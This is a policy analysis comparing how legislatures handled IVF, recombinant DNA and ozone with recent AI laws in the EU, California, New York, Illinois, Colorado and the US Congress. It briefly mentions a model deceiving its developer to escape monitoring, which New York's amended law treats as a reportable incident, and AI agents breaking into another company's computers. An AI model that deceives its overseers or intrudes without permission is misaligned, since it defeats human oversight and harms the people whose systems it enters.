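In vitro fertilisation (IVF) means fertilising an egg outside the body. The first baby conceived this way, Louise Brown, was born in northern England in July 1978. She was healthy, and no disaster followed. The dispute over IVF was mainly about the embryos doctors created in the laboratory, and whether scientists should be allowed to experiment on those that were not implanted.

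The government appointed a committee in 1982, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (Department of Health and Social Security, 1984) made 63 recommendations, according to Progress Educational Trust's *How did we get here*. The committee wanted a statutory body to license fertility clinics and embryo research, and a ban on keeping an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. At about that age, an embryo develops the first sign of a body axis and can no longer split into twins.

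A ready proposal did not lead to a quick law this time. The recommendations divided Parliament, the public and scientists (Hammond Browning, 2015, *Ethics, embryos and evidence*). In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 in favour of Enoch Powell's bill to ban all embryo research, but the bill later ran out of time. Scientists and doctors responded by setting up a voluntary licensing authority. The government, reluctant to impose its own view on a matter of conscience, held a second consultation in 1986.

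In April 1990 the House of Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow research on human embryos up to 14 days old. Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act that November, more than 12 years after the first IVF birth and six years after the Warnock report. The Act also created a licensing authority, which the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act (1990)* describes as the first of its kind in the world.

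The government delayed because it didn't want to act until it could see where a majority might form. The usual procedural obstacles can't explain the delay, since the House of Commons has no equivalent of the US Senate's 60-vote rule and the governing party had a majority of about 100 seats or more from 1983 onwards.

Waiting also reversed the result, because a law passed in 1985 would probably have banned the research that the 1990 Act allowed. In an interview quoted by BioEdge, Warnock later said the 14-day limit was the only reason her proposals got through Parliament. The limit was somewhat arbitrary, but anyone could understand it and a court could enforce it.

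### Recombinant DNA

In 1973 researchers showed that they could join DNA from different organisms and copy the result in bacteria. Some scientists feared that a harmless gut bacterium might acquire a gene that made it dangerous. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to put off certain experiments, and in February 1975 participants at an international meeting at Asilomar in California drew up safety rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, published guidelines based on them in June 1976.

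All this happened without an accident. The biochemist Maxine Singer told California legislators that the precautions were going ahead "in the absence of any demonstration" that the experiments could produce hazardous organisms (Singer (1977), in *Testimony/California State Legislature*). The guidelines required secure laboratories for the riskier work and weakened bacterial strains unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

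The public became alarmed after the scientists themselves had raised concerns. According to Time's *Doomsday*, newspapers paid little attention before Asilomar and printed scare stories afterward. Senator Edward Kennedy held his first hearings two months after Asilomar. He complained that the scientists there were making public policy in private. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, Harvard and MIT agreed to suspend some of the work while a citizens' board studied it. The city council allowed it to resume in February 1977 under rules only slightly stricter than the NIH's.

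The guidelines had a serious gap, since the NIH could enforce them only on research it funded. Zimmerman's *The Recombinant DNA Act* describes a House bill that would have extended them to all laboratories, public and private, for two years. The Environmental Law Reporter (1977) described a near consensus that some form of federal legislation would eventually control the research. It listed the remaining questions as how strict the legislation would be and how closely Congress would supervise the work.

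No bill passed. By the spring of 1977, several of the scientists who had raised the alarm had decided the danger was much smaller than they had feared. In June, 137 people attending a scientific conference signed a letter to Congress opposing Kennedy's bill, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an article hostile to regulation. Kennedy put off action in September. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) reports that the House legislation died in committee, partly because the chairs of the committee and of the subcommittee shaping the legislation disliked each other.

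This failure may have been a good outcome. The Congressional Research Service (1982), which advises Congress, wrote five years later that many people thought the early estimates of risk were exaggerated, and that successive changes to the guidelines reflected this view. The NIH could make those changes without asking Congress to amend a statute, the flexibility Collingridge recommended. But the absence of accidents doesn't prove that the early precautions were unnecessary, because they may have prevented accidents.

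An agency could regulate recombinant DNA research without a law largely because it funded the research and could withdraw a laboratory's grant. Federal officials don't have that power over companies that raise tens of billions of dollars from private investors. Scientists also became more confident that recombinant DNA research was safe as they learned more, and a legislature can't count on that happening with every technology.

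### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans because they are stable and don't burn. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland published a prediction that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy ozone. Ozone blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which can cause skin cancer, so they expected more cases. Nobody had yet measured a loss of ozone or identified anyone harmed by it.

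About half of all CFCs went into aerosol products such as hairspray and deodorant, which made the warning easy to understand. Campaigners called for boycotts. "Spray cans got a bad name at that time," Molina recalled in an interview with the Science History Institute. Consumers could respond by buying a different deodorant, without waiting for Congress or giving up much.

In August 1977, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance that it could reasonably expect to damage the ozone layer and so endanger public health or welfare. This was a clear example of an anticipatory law, since the agency did not have to wait for proof of harm. In March 1978, according to the reference publisher EBSCO, the EPA and two other agencies announced a ban on most aerosols containing CFCs, with exemptions for some medical inhalers and aircraft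 maintenance products. The agencies relied mostly on older laws for the ban, so the new authority was less important at first than the dates might suggest.

After the ban, progress slowed for several years. CFCs in refrigerators and industrial solvents were harder to replace, and environmentalists sued the EPA in 1984 to make it use its 1977 powers. In 1985 British scientists led by Joseph Farman reported that spring ozone over Antarctica had fallen by as much as 40% since the early 1970s, far more than the models had predicted (EBSCO's *Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone*). Two years later, before scientists had fully established what caused the ozone hole, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to freeze CFC production and then halve it before the end of the century.

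The largest American producer, DuPont, had announced its support for international limits in 1986. It expected to sell substitutes and preferred a global rule to one that applied only to American companies. Had DuPont continued to oppose limits, the treaty would have faced much stronger opposition.

### Comparing the delays

The table shows the time from the first use of a technology, or from the first warning for ozone, to the signing or passage of the law. Britain's Medicines Act has its own row.

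| Law | Technology or warning | Large harm known | Law passed or agreed | Time from technology or warning | Time from known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug law | Liquid sulfanilamide, September 1937 | October 1937 | June 1938 | 9 months | 8 months |
| US drug amendments | Thalidomide, 1957 | November 1961 | October 1962 | 5 years | 11 months |
| UK Medicines Act | Thalidomide, 1958 in Britain | November 1961 | October 1968 | 10 years | 7 years |
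| US space and education laws | Sputnik, October 1957 | None | July and September 1958 | 10 and 11 months | – |
| UK embryology law | First IVF birth, July 1978 | None | November 1990 | 12 years | – |
| US recombinant DNA bills | First experiments, 1973 | None | None passed | – | – |
| US ozone authority | Prediction, June 1974 | None | August 1977 | 3 years | – |
| Montreal Protocol | Prediction, June 1974 | None, but ozone hole measured in 1985 | September 1987 | 13 years | – |

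The two American drug laws took longer to produce than the time between disaster and passage suggests. Congress had been debating a drug bill for more than four years before the Elixir killed anyone, and Kefauver had held hearings for more than two years before most Americans heard of thalidomide. Britain had no comparable bill ready and took years to pass a law, even though its disaster was worse. A legislature that starts drafting only after an AI disaster will probably take years too, unless it accepts a hurried law.

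A ready proposal wasn't enough by itself either. Warnock's recommendations waited six years, Copeland's bill five, and the recombinant DNA bills never passed.

The laws passed without a disaster also tended to cost those affected little or to benefit them. NASA brought contracts to many congressional districts. The aerosol ban fell mainly on products for which companies already had substitutes, and the embryology law gave researchers a secure legal right to do work that Parliament had nearly banned. None of these laws resembles one that forces several very rich companies to delay their most valuable product.

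### Rivalry, commissions and measurements

After Sputnik, rivalry with the Soviet Union prompted new laws, as a disaster might have. It did so faster than an expert commission or a scientific warning did, probably because each political party could accuse the other of letting the country fall behind. But the rivalry encouraged the United States to build more rockets, and senators who fear China may likewise prefer to speed up AI.

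In Britain, an expert commission produced a detailed plan that eventually became law, but it couldn't make the matter urgent. Ministers had a respectable reason to wait two years for the plan, and then argued over it for another six. The commission's greatest contribution was probably the 14-day limit, a rule that a majority could support despite the dispute about when human life deserves protection.

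Nearly everyone interpreted measurements of the ozone hole in the same way. Scientists knew roughly how much ozone there ought to be, and losing 40% of it was plainly bad. By contrast, many people consider an increase in METR's time horizon good news. To have an effect similar to the ozone measurements, a measurement of AI would have to track something hardly anyone wants, such as how often models break into computers without permission.

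Public concern mostly followed the experts. Scientists raised the alarm over recombinant DNA and ozone, a senator publicised thalidomide to save his bill, and people in Washington worried more about Sputnik than people in Minnesota did. This fits Lippmann's view that insiders deal with most questions before the public notices them. The aerosol boycott is the best example of the public acting before the government, though people were responding to a warning from two chemists. In Britain, the public was too divided to lead or follow.

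Low public awareness therefore did not block any of these laws. Organised opposition was a bigger obstacle to the drug bills, and disagreement among experts was a bigger obstacle to the recombinant DNA bills.

### What six histories can't establish

Six well-known histories are not a random sample. Historians write mostly about laws that passed, and few records remain of technologies that people worried about briefly and then forgot. The recombinant DNA bills, which did not pass, are a partial exception only because the controversy was famous.

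A list of the laws that passed cannot show whether disasters make laws more likely. Suppose 100 technologies led to 16 laws, eight after disasters and eight without one. If ten of the technologies had disasters, 80% of those ten led to a law, compared with 9% of the other 90. If 50 had disasters, 16% of the technologies in each group led to a law. A disaster made a law nine times as likely in the first case and made no difference in the second, but a historian who studied only the 16 laws could not tell the two cases apart. Doing so would require counting the disasters that led to no law and the technologies that had neither a disaster nor a law.

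The order of events within each case is better evidence. Congress failed to pass Copeland's bill for four years, then passed a stronger one within months of the deaths, so the deaths probably mattered. But the House and Senate had settled their dispute over advertising in March 1938, which might have allowed a weaker bill to pass even without the disaster.

These technologies differ from AI most in their pace of change. CFCs were the same chemicals in 1987 as in 1974, so the 13-year delay allowed more of them into the air but did not make the treaty's definitions obsolete. Technical change was even less of a problem for the 14-day limit on embryo research. Laboratories could not keep human embryos alive for nearly that long in 1990, and they came close to the limit only in 2016.

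An AI law with a fixed technical threshold could not be expected to last 26 years. Congress passed the Space Act in less than ten months, the fastest response in this section to a technology that had harmed nobody. In that time, the frontier time horizon would grow about 2.6-fold if it doubled every seven months, or 5.5-fold if it doubled every four. Over the three years that Congress took to legislate on ozone, it would grow more than 40-fold at the slower rate and about 700-fold at the faster one.

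## AI laws passed without a disaster: the European Union and the US states

Since 2024 the European Union and four American states have passed major AI laws without waiting for a large AI disaster. Colorado's never took effect in its original form, and the others vary widely in how much they require. To judge whether these laws show foresight, we need to know whether voters were pressing for each one, whether legislators had a past or a predicted harm in mind, and what legislators gave up to pass it.

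### The EU AI Act before and after ChatGPT

The European Commission proposes EU laws. The Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, where national ministers sit, each decide what to change and then negotiate a common text. In April 2021 the Commission proposed an AI Act that classified AI systems by their use. It would ban a few uses, such as governments scoring citizens on their behaviour. Companies selling AI systems for "high-risk" uses, such as ranking job applicants or assessing credit, would have to manage the risks, check their data, keep records and let humans oversee the system. Most other AI systems would face few rules or none.

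This approach works poorly for a general-purpose model, because the same model can write a poem, rank job applicants or help someone create malware. Governments noticed this problem before most voters had heard of such models. The Council began discussing the issue in late 2021 and agreed its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That position would have applied some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems, but left the Commission to work out the details.

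The Parliament went further in June 2023, voting 499 to 28 for a version that gave the developers of these models their own duties, regardless of how customers used the models. In November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the duties with codes of conduct that would at first carry no penalties. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were young companies that hoped to compete with OpenAI. After three days of talks in December, negotiators agreed on two levels of duty.

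Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to businesses that build on it, have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A common rule of thumb for the number of operations is

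C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the line. The Commission can move the line without asking the Parliament and Council for a new law, though either can object.

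The Council of the EU had already been working on general-purpose models for a year when ChatGPT was released, but it had planned to leave the rules for them until later. The final Act instead has a separate chapter on them, with its own enforcement. The jump in capability probably accounts for much of that difference, and it could affect the law because the bill was still open. If the EU had finished the law in the summer of 2022, it would have needed a second one to cover the models that people came to worry about most.

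The Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, more than five years after the Act was proposed. Over that period, a time horizon that doubles every seven months would grow about 500-fold.

There is little sign that voters were pressing for any of this. In a 2017 Eurobarometer survey, 88% of respondents said that robots and AI require careful management, but this doesn't show how much the issue mattered to them. Some of the harms that legislators had in mind had already happened, while others were forecast. Dutch tax officials, relying partly on a risk-scoring algorithm, had wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. This strengthened the case for the high-risk rules, though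 the Commission had already promised a law in 2019. There was no comparable scandal to support the case for the systemic-risk duties.

To get the Act passed, the Parliament accepted police exceptions to its proposed ban on live facial recognition in public places. It also accepted lighter duties for most general-purpose models than it had wanted.

### The postponement of 2026

The high-risk duties were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026. The technical standards for complying with them were late, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties as part of a wider effort to simplify EU rules. Talks failed on 29 April 2026 but succeeded on 7 May after nine hours, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. The Council gave final approval on 29 June. The amendment appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July, which Garrigues'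 *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* calls the very last minute. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties would have begun to apply.

Stand-alone systems, including those for hiring, education, credit and policing, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, a delay of 16 months. AI inside products such as medical devices and machinery has until 2 August 2028. That delay is shorter, at 12 months, because the original Act had already given products an extra year.

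The amendment was meant to reduce the burden on companies and fix practical problems, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). However, the National Law Review warns companies not to mistake it for a general pause. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment also widened the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and added prohibitions on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

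So the EU postponed the rules it had designed in 2021 but kept to schedule with those it wrote in a hurry after ChatGPT. The older rules affect far more organisations. Hospitals, banks and lift makers may all have to follow them, whereas only a few companies train models large enough to meet the systemic-risk threshold. If the new date holds, job applicants rejected by software will first get the Act's full protection more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the law.

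### California's first attempt

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, was the first serious American attempt to regulate frontier models by law. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to a later summary by a California State Assembly committee, its main provisions would have required developers to adopt a safety protocol and a means of shutting the model down before training began, and to assess the risks and put safeguards in place before release. The bill would also have prohibited release if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm, required an annual outside audit from 2026, and created a state board to oversee developers.

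The bill's supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, and campaign groups such as Encode Justice. Anthropic asked for changes, got several of them and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress opposed it. *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense lobbying campaign by the industry, which expected the bill to become a national standard.

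Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and accepted that California might have to act alone. His main objection was that the bill selected models by cost and computing power. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that a large model would face strict rules even when someone used it for a trivial task. He wanted a law based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do.

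The point about smaller models is sound. If better training methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched in three years with 10^26/27, or about 4 × 10^24. That is below both the EU's threshold and California's, so a law with a fixed threshold would miss the newer model even though it was equally capable.

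### SB 53

Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on an alternative to SB 1047. The group included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill. In their June 2025 report, they recommended that companies publish more about their safety practices, that the state collect reports of incidents, and that the law protect employees who raise concerns. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on the report. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. His office presented the law as a boost to both innovation and public safety in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

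SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law does not ban the release of a dangerous model or require audits or a shutdown capability. Anthropic endorsed it, but some trade groups still objected.

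Newsom's stated objections to the first bill don't explain well why he signed the second. SB 53 also selects models by computing power, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, and its strictest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. Its scope still doesn't depend on whether anyone is using the model for something dangerous. The two bills differ much more in their duties than in their scope. Newsom also had an expert report to cite, which may have mattered because he had asked for evidence, and another year had passed without a federal law.

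Polls commissioned by SB 1047's supporters had found large majorities for it, but they had the usual weaknesses of advocacy polls. Nothing suggests that many Californians would have changed their vote over either SB 1047 or SB 53. Both bills dealt mainly with harms that had been predicted but had not yet happened, such as a model helping someone to build a biological weapon. To get a law passed, Wiener left the power to stop a model's release out of SB 53.

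### New York

New York repeated the sequence within a year. The state senate passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act almost unanimously on 12 June 2025, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The act also covered smaller models trained on a frontier model's output if the training cost more than $5 million, which would have partly closed the gap Newsom had complained about.

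A New York governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will amend it the following year. Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations by proposing to replace nearly all of the bill with the wording of SB 53, as Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports. Industry lobbyists had argued that companies needed uniform state laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Hochul herself objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the act in December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026. They take effect on 1 January 2027.

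The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, lost the ban on dangerous releases and the clause on smaller models. New York's maximum fines fell by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each repeated one. For a company that counts as large, $3 million is at most 0.6% of annual revenue. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

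The amendment also changed the test for a large developer from spending on computing to revenue. A start-up that had raised $2 billion and spent $300 million on training, but earned only $50 million, would have been a large developer under the first text. Under the Assembly's version of the amendment, New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, it would still have to report incidents, but the clause on fines wouldn't cover it because that clause applies only to large developers.

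The amendment may have weakened the law most by narrowing the definition of an incident. Under the first text, a company had to report the theft of a model if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the amendment, a theft or a loss of control over a model counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a thief copies a frontier model in March and hurts nobody until June, the company need not tell the state before June. The main exception to the injury requirement is a model that, outside a test, deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The state therefore gets rather little warning of a catastrophe, although large developers must also send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

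The sponsors did win some improvements on California's law. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred, while California allows 15 days. They must describe "in detail" how they "handle" each risk, whereas Hochul's first proposal would have let them describe how they "approach" it. Developers fund a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules.

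Neither sponsor claimed to be responding to a disaster. Gounardes (2025) compared the bill to seatbelts and airbags. Bores spoke of "seeing around the corner" in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), which also warned that the policy window might close soon and accused the industry of spending millions against the bill. Few voters seem to have been pressing for the act, but its opponents noticed its sponsors. Bores was a candidate in the following June's Manhattan primary, on which AI companies and their critics spent heavily.

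### Illinois and the return of the audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It copies most of California's law and New York's 72-hour deadline. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, highlight its new requirement, an annual independent audit. Developers must file a disclosure statement with the state from 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin a year later.

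The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a bill, includes rules on the auditor's independence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer then publishes a redacted version.

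But the auditor doesn't judge whether the model is safe, as Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, points out in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). A developer could promise four inadequate precautions, take all four and pass. TechNet, an industry group, worried instead that auditors would have to make subjective judgments because no national standards exist.

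The House passed the bill unanimously, and only five senators voted against it. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. This was a considerable change for OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, another bill that required annual audits. OpenAI told an Illinois committee that it preferred a federal law but that matching laws in three large states could set a national direction.

Illinois's legislators cited past harms as well as future ones. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, mentioned a mass shooting that he said AI had inspired and an AI-assisted attack on a water utility. He also alluded to Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had considered too dangerous as a cyberweapon to release to the public. In the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, the Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, said the aim was to act "before a preventable catastrophe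 occurs".

Mythos is close to the hypothetical hacking model that the theories of lawmaking differed on, and Illinois passed a law within three months of Mythos's announcement. This fits Kingdon's model well, since Illinois had laws from California and New York to copy. But those states had passed their laws before Mythos existed, so Illinois might have done the same without it.

The table compares the five texts. The vetoed bill and New York's first version are more similar to each other than to the laws that replaced them.

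| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE, first text | RAISE, amended | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bans release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | No | No | No | From 2028 |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the computing cost of training, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
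| Takes effect | – | January 2026 | – | January 2027 | January 2027, audits and frameworks January 2028 |

### Colorado

Colorado's law of May 2024 required companies that make or use AI for important decisions about people, in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and health care, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Companies would have had to assess the system's effects, tell people about its use, and let anyone turned down appeal. The law resembled the EU's rules for high-risk AI and was the first broad law of its kind in the United States.

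Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law with open reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. They failed to agree on changes in the spring of 2025, so that August they postponed it to the end of June 2026. In May 2026, legislators replaced it with a narrower law. No company had to obey the original and no court ruled on a case under it, so nobody knows whether it would have reduced discrimination or cost as much as businesses feared.

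Researchers had been documenting biased hiring and lending software for years, so the sponsors could make a stronger case that harm had already occurred than their counterparts in California or New York, but the law still did not survive. No single scandal had produced victims whom voters would recognise, and there was no sign that many voters demanded the law or protested when it ended.

Opposition is a better explanation. Frontier laws bind a handful of companies, mostly based in California, while Colorado's law would have bound employers, landlords, lenders and hospitals in every legislator's district. Copeland's drug bill similarly threatened manufacturers and druggists in the 1930s. President Trump also singled out Colorado's law in his December 2025 order against state AI laws. The original sponsors had conceded relatively little to pass their bill in 2024, exempting small businesses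 from some duties. The larger concessions came afterwards.

### Foresight, or light duties

These laws show that legislatures can act even when voters are not angry and nobody has died. Legislators in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois all wrote rules for catastrophes that had not happened, on a subject that hardly any voters named as the most important problem facing their country or the continent. The American laws passed over the objections of the Trump administration and of well-funded parts of the industry. Insiders settled the matter without waiting for the public, as Lippmann thought they usually did.

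A sceptic would reply that the laws passed because they required little. New York's legislature more or less conceded this when it wrote that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice". On that view, the laws mainly require the leading companies to continue what they had begun voluntarily and to report serious incidents to the state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that the three state laws have in effect created a national standard, which is easier for a company to comply with than fifty different ones.

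California and New York provide the best evidence for the sceptic, because each state considered a strict text and a mild one within about a year, with no disaster in between. Only the mild text survived both times. Comparing the laws by how many organisations they bind suggests that this matters too:

| Law or part of a law | Who has to follow it | Can the government stop a release or use? | Outcome |
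|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047; RAISE, first text | A few developers | Yes | Vetoed; rewritten before taking effect |
| SB 53; RAISE, amended; SB 315 | A few developers | Not simply because a model is dangerous | In force, or due in January 2027 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Their developers, with the strictest duties for a few | Yes | Applied on schedule |
| EU high-risk duties | Businesses and public bodies in many sectors | Yes | Postponed by 12 to 16 months |
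| Colorado, 2024 law | Businesses across the state | Yes, through the courts | Replaced before taking effect |

The European duties for general-purpose models are the main exception to the sceptical account. They require developers of the largest models to reduce risks as well as describe them, and the Commission can order a company to withdraw a model. France, Germany and Italy tried and failed to remove binding duties. However, the Commission's enforcement powers are only a few months old, and it may be reluctant to use them against a popular American product.

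The sceptic's account also fits governors better than legislatures. California's legislature passed SB 1047 and New York's passed the first RAISE Act, so both were willing to ban dangerous releases without a disaster or a mobilised electorate. In both states the governor then objected. Governors answer for the whole state's economy and may have national ambitions, so they have more to fear from losing an industry than legislators do. But legislators may also vote more boldly when they expect the governor to soften a bill, and in that case the near-unanimous vote in Albany makes them look more determined than they were.

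Each new state law has also tightened the rules a little. New York set a shorter reporting deadline than California's and created an office to supervise developers, and Illinois brought back the audit requirement from the failed SB 1047. Bores had said that New York's law proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling". This sequence supports the argument, discussed in a later section, for starting with modest duties. But Colorado and the EU moved in the other direction, and no state has yet revived the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

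The mild laws may constrain companies more than they seem to. A large developer must follow its own framework or pay a fine. For example, the state can penalise a developer that releases a model able to do most of the work of designing a biological weapon after promising in writing not to. But the developer can rewrite its promise at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Whether these laws ever delay a dangerous release therefore depends largely on what each company promises and whether it would be too embarrassed to withdraw the promise.

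## The US Congress from ChatGPT to the 2026 elections

By July 2026, California, New York and Illinois all had laws on frontier models, but Congress had passed none. In less than four years, its members had seen ChatGPT appear, teenagers make fake nude pictures of their classmates, one AI company announce a model it thought too dangerous to release, and another company's AI agents break into a third company's computers. Of these, only the fake pictures had led Congress to pass a major AI law by early December 2026.

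### Hearings and forums in 2023

In May 2023, Sam Altman proposed federal AI licences to a Senate subcommittee. The next month Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, announced a series of private meetings called the AI Insight Forums, because he thought ordinary hearings would not be enough. He held nine between September and December and invited more than 150 people. Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates came to the first, along with union and civil rights leaders, and more than 60 senators attended. When Schumer asked the guests whether the government should have a role in regulating AI, they all raised their hands.

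That agreement meant little because the question was so vague. Altman wanted licences and the unions wanted protection for workers, but both could say yes to "a role". A poll showing 80% support for "regulation" has the same problem. The later forums covered jobs, elections, privacy, copyright, catastrophic risks and national security. In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap that proposed spending at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence and left the committees to write any laws. ChatGPT had been out for more than 17 months by then, and the presidential election was less than six months away.

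Kingdon's model explains the outcome fairly well. The problem had wide attention in 2023, but no bill was ready. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had a one-page outline of a licensing system, and most of their colleagues spent the months of greatest interest learning the basics of AI. The politics were also unfavorable, since Democrats held the Senate and Republicans held the House, which went without a Speaker for three weeks that October. A Senate committee approved an AI bill by John Thune and Amy Klobuchar in 2024, but the full Senate never voted on it. Thune and Klobuchar were still working on a successor two years later, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

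In October 2023, before the forums had finished, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Because this was an executive order and not a statute, President Trump was able to revoke it himself on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

### Fake intimate images and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

In October 2023 a student in Texas used AI to turn classmates' photographs into nude pictures and shared them on Snapchat. One of the girls was 14, and her family spent about nine months trying to get the pictures removed. Girls at a New Jersey high school had a similar experience that month.

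Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or made with AI, and requires websites and apps to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent that December, but the House did not vote before the Congress ended, so the sponsors had to reintroduce it. The Senate passed it again in February 2025, and the House passed it in April by 409 to 2. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, 19 months after the incident in Texas.

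The victims clearly helped the TAKE IT DOWN Act, because the girls and their parents could tell legislators what had happened to them. But visible victims are not enough to pass a bill. The whole country knew about the children killed at Sandy Hook, and the background-check bill still fell six votes short. Unlike that bill, the TAKE IT DOWN Act had almost no powerful opponents. Large platforms supported it, the president's wife campaigned for it, and the main objections came from civil liberties groups, which feared that websites would delete lawful pictures to be safe. The act also left state laws largely alone.

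### Attempts to override state laws

Three days after Trump signed the act, the House passed a budget bill by a single vote. One of its clauses would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without setting federal rules in their place. At least one Republican who voted for the bill, Marjorie Taylor Greene, said afterwards that she hadn't known the clause was there.

To keep the ban within the Senate's special rules for budget bills, Cruz tied it to federal money for broadband. Republican governors objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee briefly agreed to a compromise, then moved to delete the clause. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it on 1 July 2025 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

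The vote was less decisive than it looks, because once the ban was certain to lose, its supporters had nothing to gain from an unpopular vote. Cruz himself voted to delete it. Within months, the ban's backers tried and failed to put a similar provision into the annual defence bill, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

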